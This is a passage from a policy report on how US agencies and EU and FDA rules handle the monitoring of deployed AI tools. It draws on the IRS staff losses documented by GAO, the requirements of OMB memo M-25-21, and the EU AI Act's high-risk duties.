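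| Prompt notice of faults that other customers report | Look for the same fault before its own alarm |
| Permission to test the live service with private cases | Confirm a repair without relying on the vendor's tests |

Using a fixed model version blocks improvements as well as faults, and vendors eventually retire old models. It also doesn't prevent some faults, such as Anthropic's misrouted requests in 2025, so the office still has to run its own tests.

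Federal guidance recommends some of these terms. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets policy for US agencies, covered their use of AI in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum encourages agencies to consider contract terms on performance monitoring and to retain rights to their data. It also advises them to make sure that vendors don't train on the test data. These recommendations don't include notice of changes or a fixed version, and they all apply "where practicable".

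Agencies may be slow to learn which terms work. *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports GAO's finding that agencies don't systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases.

### What the tax agency lost

Monitoring requires several kinds of staff. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost some of nearly every kind in 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-26-107522), an audit published in March 2026.

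An office needs technical staff who can trace a fault. Between January and May 2025, the IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI full or part time, about 10% of its staff. Most of them had designed, developed or overseen AI projects. On a separate team under the chief technology officer, half the staff left and two staffing contracts lapsed. The IRS then paused or suspended that team's support for 10 of its 11 AI projects.

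Someone also has to know which tools are in use and who is responsible for them. The AI governance team, which maintained the list of tools, lost over three-quarters of its staff and contractors. Because people left at short notice, those who remained could find it hard to tell whether a project was active, paused or cancelled, and an alarm from such a project's tool might reach nobody. GAO also found that some AI-enabled tools for building criminal cases were missing from the list.

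An agency needs staff who understand its vendor contracts. About 80% of the IRS's AI uses involved some contracting, and the procurement office lost over 40% of its staff in May and June 2025. When Treasury and the Department of Government Efficiency asked about particular contracts, officials struggled to answer some of the questions because the staff who knew the technical details had left. They would presumably have had the same trouble working out whether a vendor had to give them its logs after a tool failed.

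The loss of tax auditors may be the hardest to offset with software. IRS officials told GAO that fewer auditors would mean fewer completed audits, and so less data to retrain the models used to choose which returns to audit. Completed audits are also the reviewed cases used to check those models, so with fewer of them the IRS would take longer to notice that a model is getting worse and to fix it.

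GAO didn't measure the tools' error rates, so its audit doesn't show that the departures caused any errors. But the workload grew as staff left. The IRS listed 126 AI uses in June 2025 and 225 by December, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), although some of the increase may come from better reporting. The IRS was also under a hiring freeze and had no plan to fill the gaps in AI skills. It agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to make such a plan.

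The IRS's inspector general, TIGTA, separately recommended a plan with metrics for monitoring the audit-selection models and correcting drift. The IRS agreed, subject to staffing constraints, according to Accounting Today.

None of this shows what monitoring costs. The research unit estimated that it spent over $28 million on AI in fiscal year 2025, but the estimate covers all its AI work and leaves out ongoing maintenance and some staff costs.

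### What US agencies must do

M-25-21 requires monitoring but not real-time detection. For "high-impact" AI, agencies must carry out "testing and periodic human review of AI use cases, where feasible". They must design the monitoring to detect changes in the tool, its data and how people use it. The memo sets no error rate, sample size or maximum delay, so an annual review could arguably satisfy it.

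Agencies must also provide human oversight and, "when practicable", a fail-safe. "When appropriate", they must offer people harmed by an AI-enabled decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal. If a high-impact use doesn't meet these minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using it. A tool's error rate can double without triggering that duty, as long as the agency still follows the practices.

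Limited pilots are exempt from the memo's requirements under certain conditions. Software that only follows fixed, human-written rules doesn't count as AI, so the memo wouldn't have covered VA's automated survivors' benefits. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with nobody left to do the work by hand could plausibly ask for such a waiver.

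The biggest gap concerns decision-support tools in general. AI is high-impact only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI used this way in benefit decisions and patient diagnosis is high-impact, but its list of presumed categories doesn't include patent examination. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies had decided that 110 uses in the presumed categories were not high-impact, often because of the "principal basis" test. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called that definition "extremely narrow".

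According to an August 2026 interpretation by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record first. It is a principal basis if the official merely ratifies it (MeriTalk, *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*). The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because an examiner who reads the file and agrees with the tool leaves much the same record as one who agrees without reading it. To show that its reviews are independent, an agency would need evidence like that from planted errors or from having examiners answer before they see the tool's output.

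Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply with the memo. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that compliance varied widely among the 28 agencies it contacted. VA had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others from deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its published inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. The Department of Commerce, which includes USPTO, had neither replied nor posted an update.

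An unofficial tally, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, counts 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported having established ongoing monitoring for 40 of them and working on it for 87. They gave no answer for the other 318. Neither a missing answer nor a completed form proves whether a tool was monitored.

The IRS's documentation was still incomplete after the deadline. According to ExecutiveGov, TIGTA examined five high-impact uses and found that two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data-quality testing, although staff said they had checked the data. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026.

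### Europe and medical devices

The European Union's AI Act divides the duties between vendor and user more explicitly. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and both the provider (usually the vendor) and the organisation that uses the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for patent decisions. The user must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the user has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life.

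Few offices have to do any of this yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Patent classification isn't a listed use, and even a tool for a listed use can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exemption raises some of the same questions as the American "principal basis" test.

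The Act sets no time limit for detecting a fault either. Providers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but that period starts only when they learn of the incident, so a fault that nobody notices never triggers the deadline.

The same is true of medical devices in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires manufacturers to report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction within 30 days of learning of it. But a hospital may never connect a missed brain bleed with the software that missed it, especially if the radiologist missed it too. The FDA also lets manufacturers agree with it in advance on a plan for future updates, including how they will test each one. Those tests could catch a faulty update before release but not a later change in the patients. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI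 devices in real use, including how to detect drift. It said the request was for discussion and set no new requirements.
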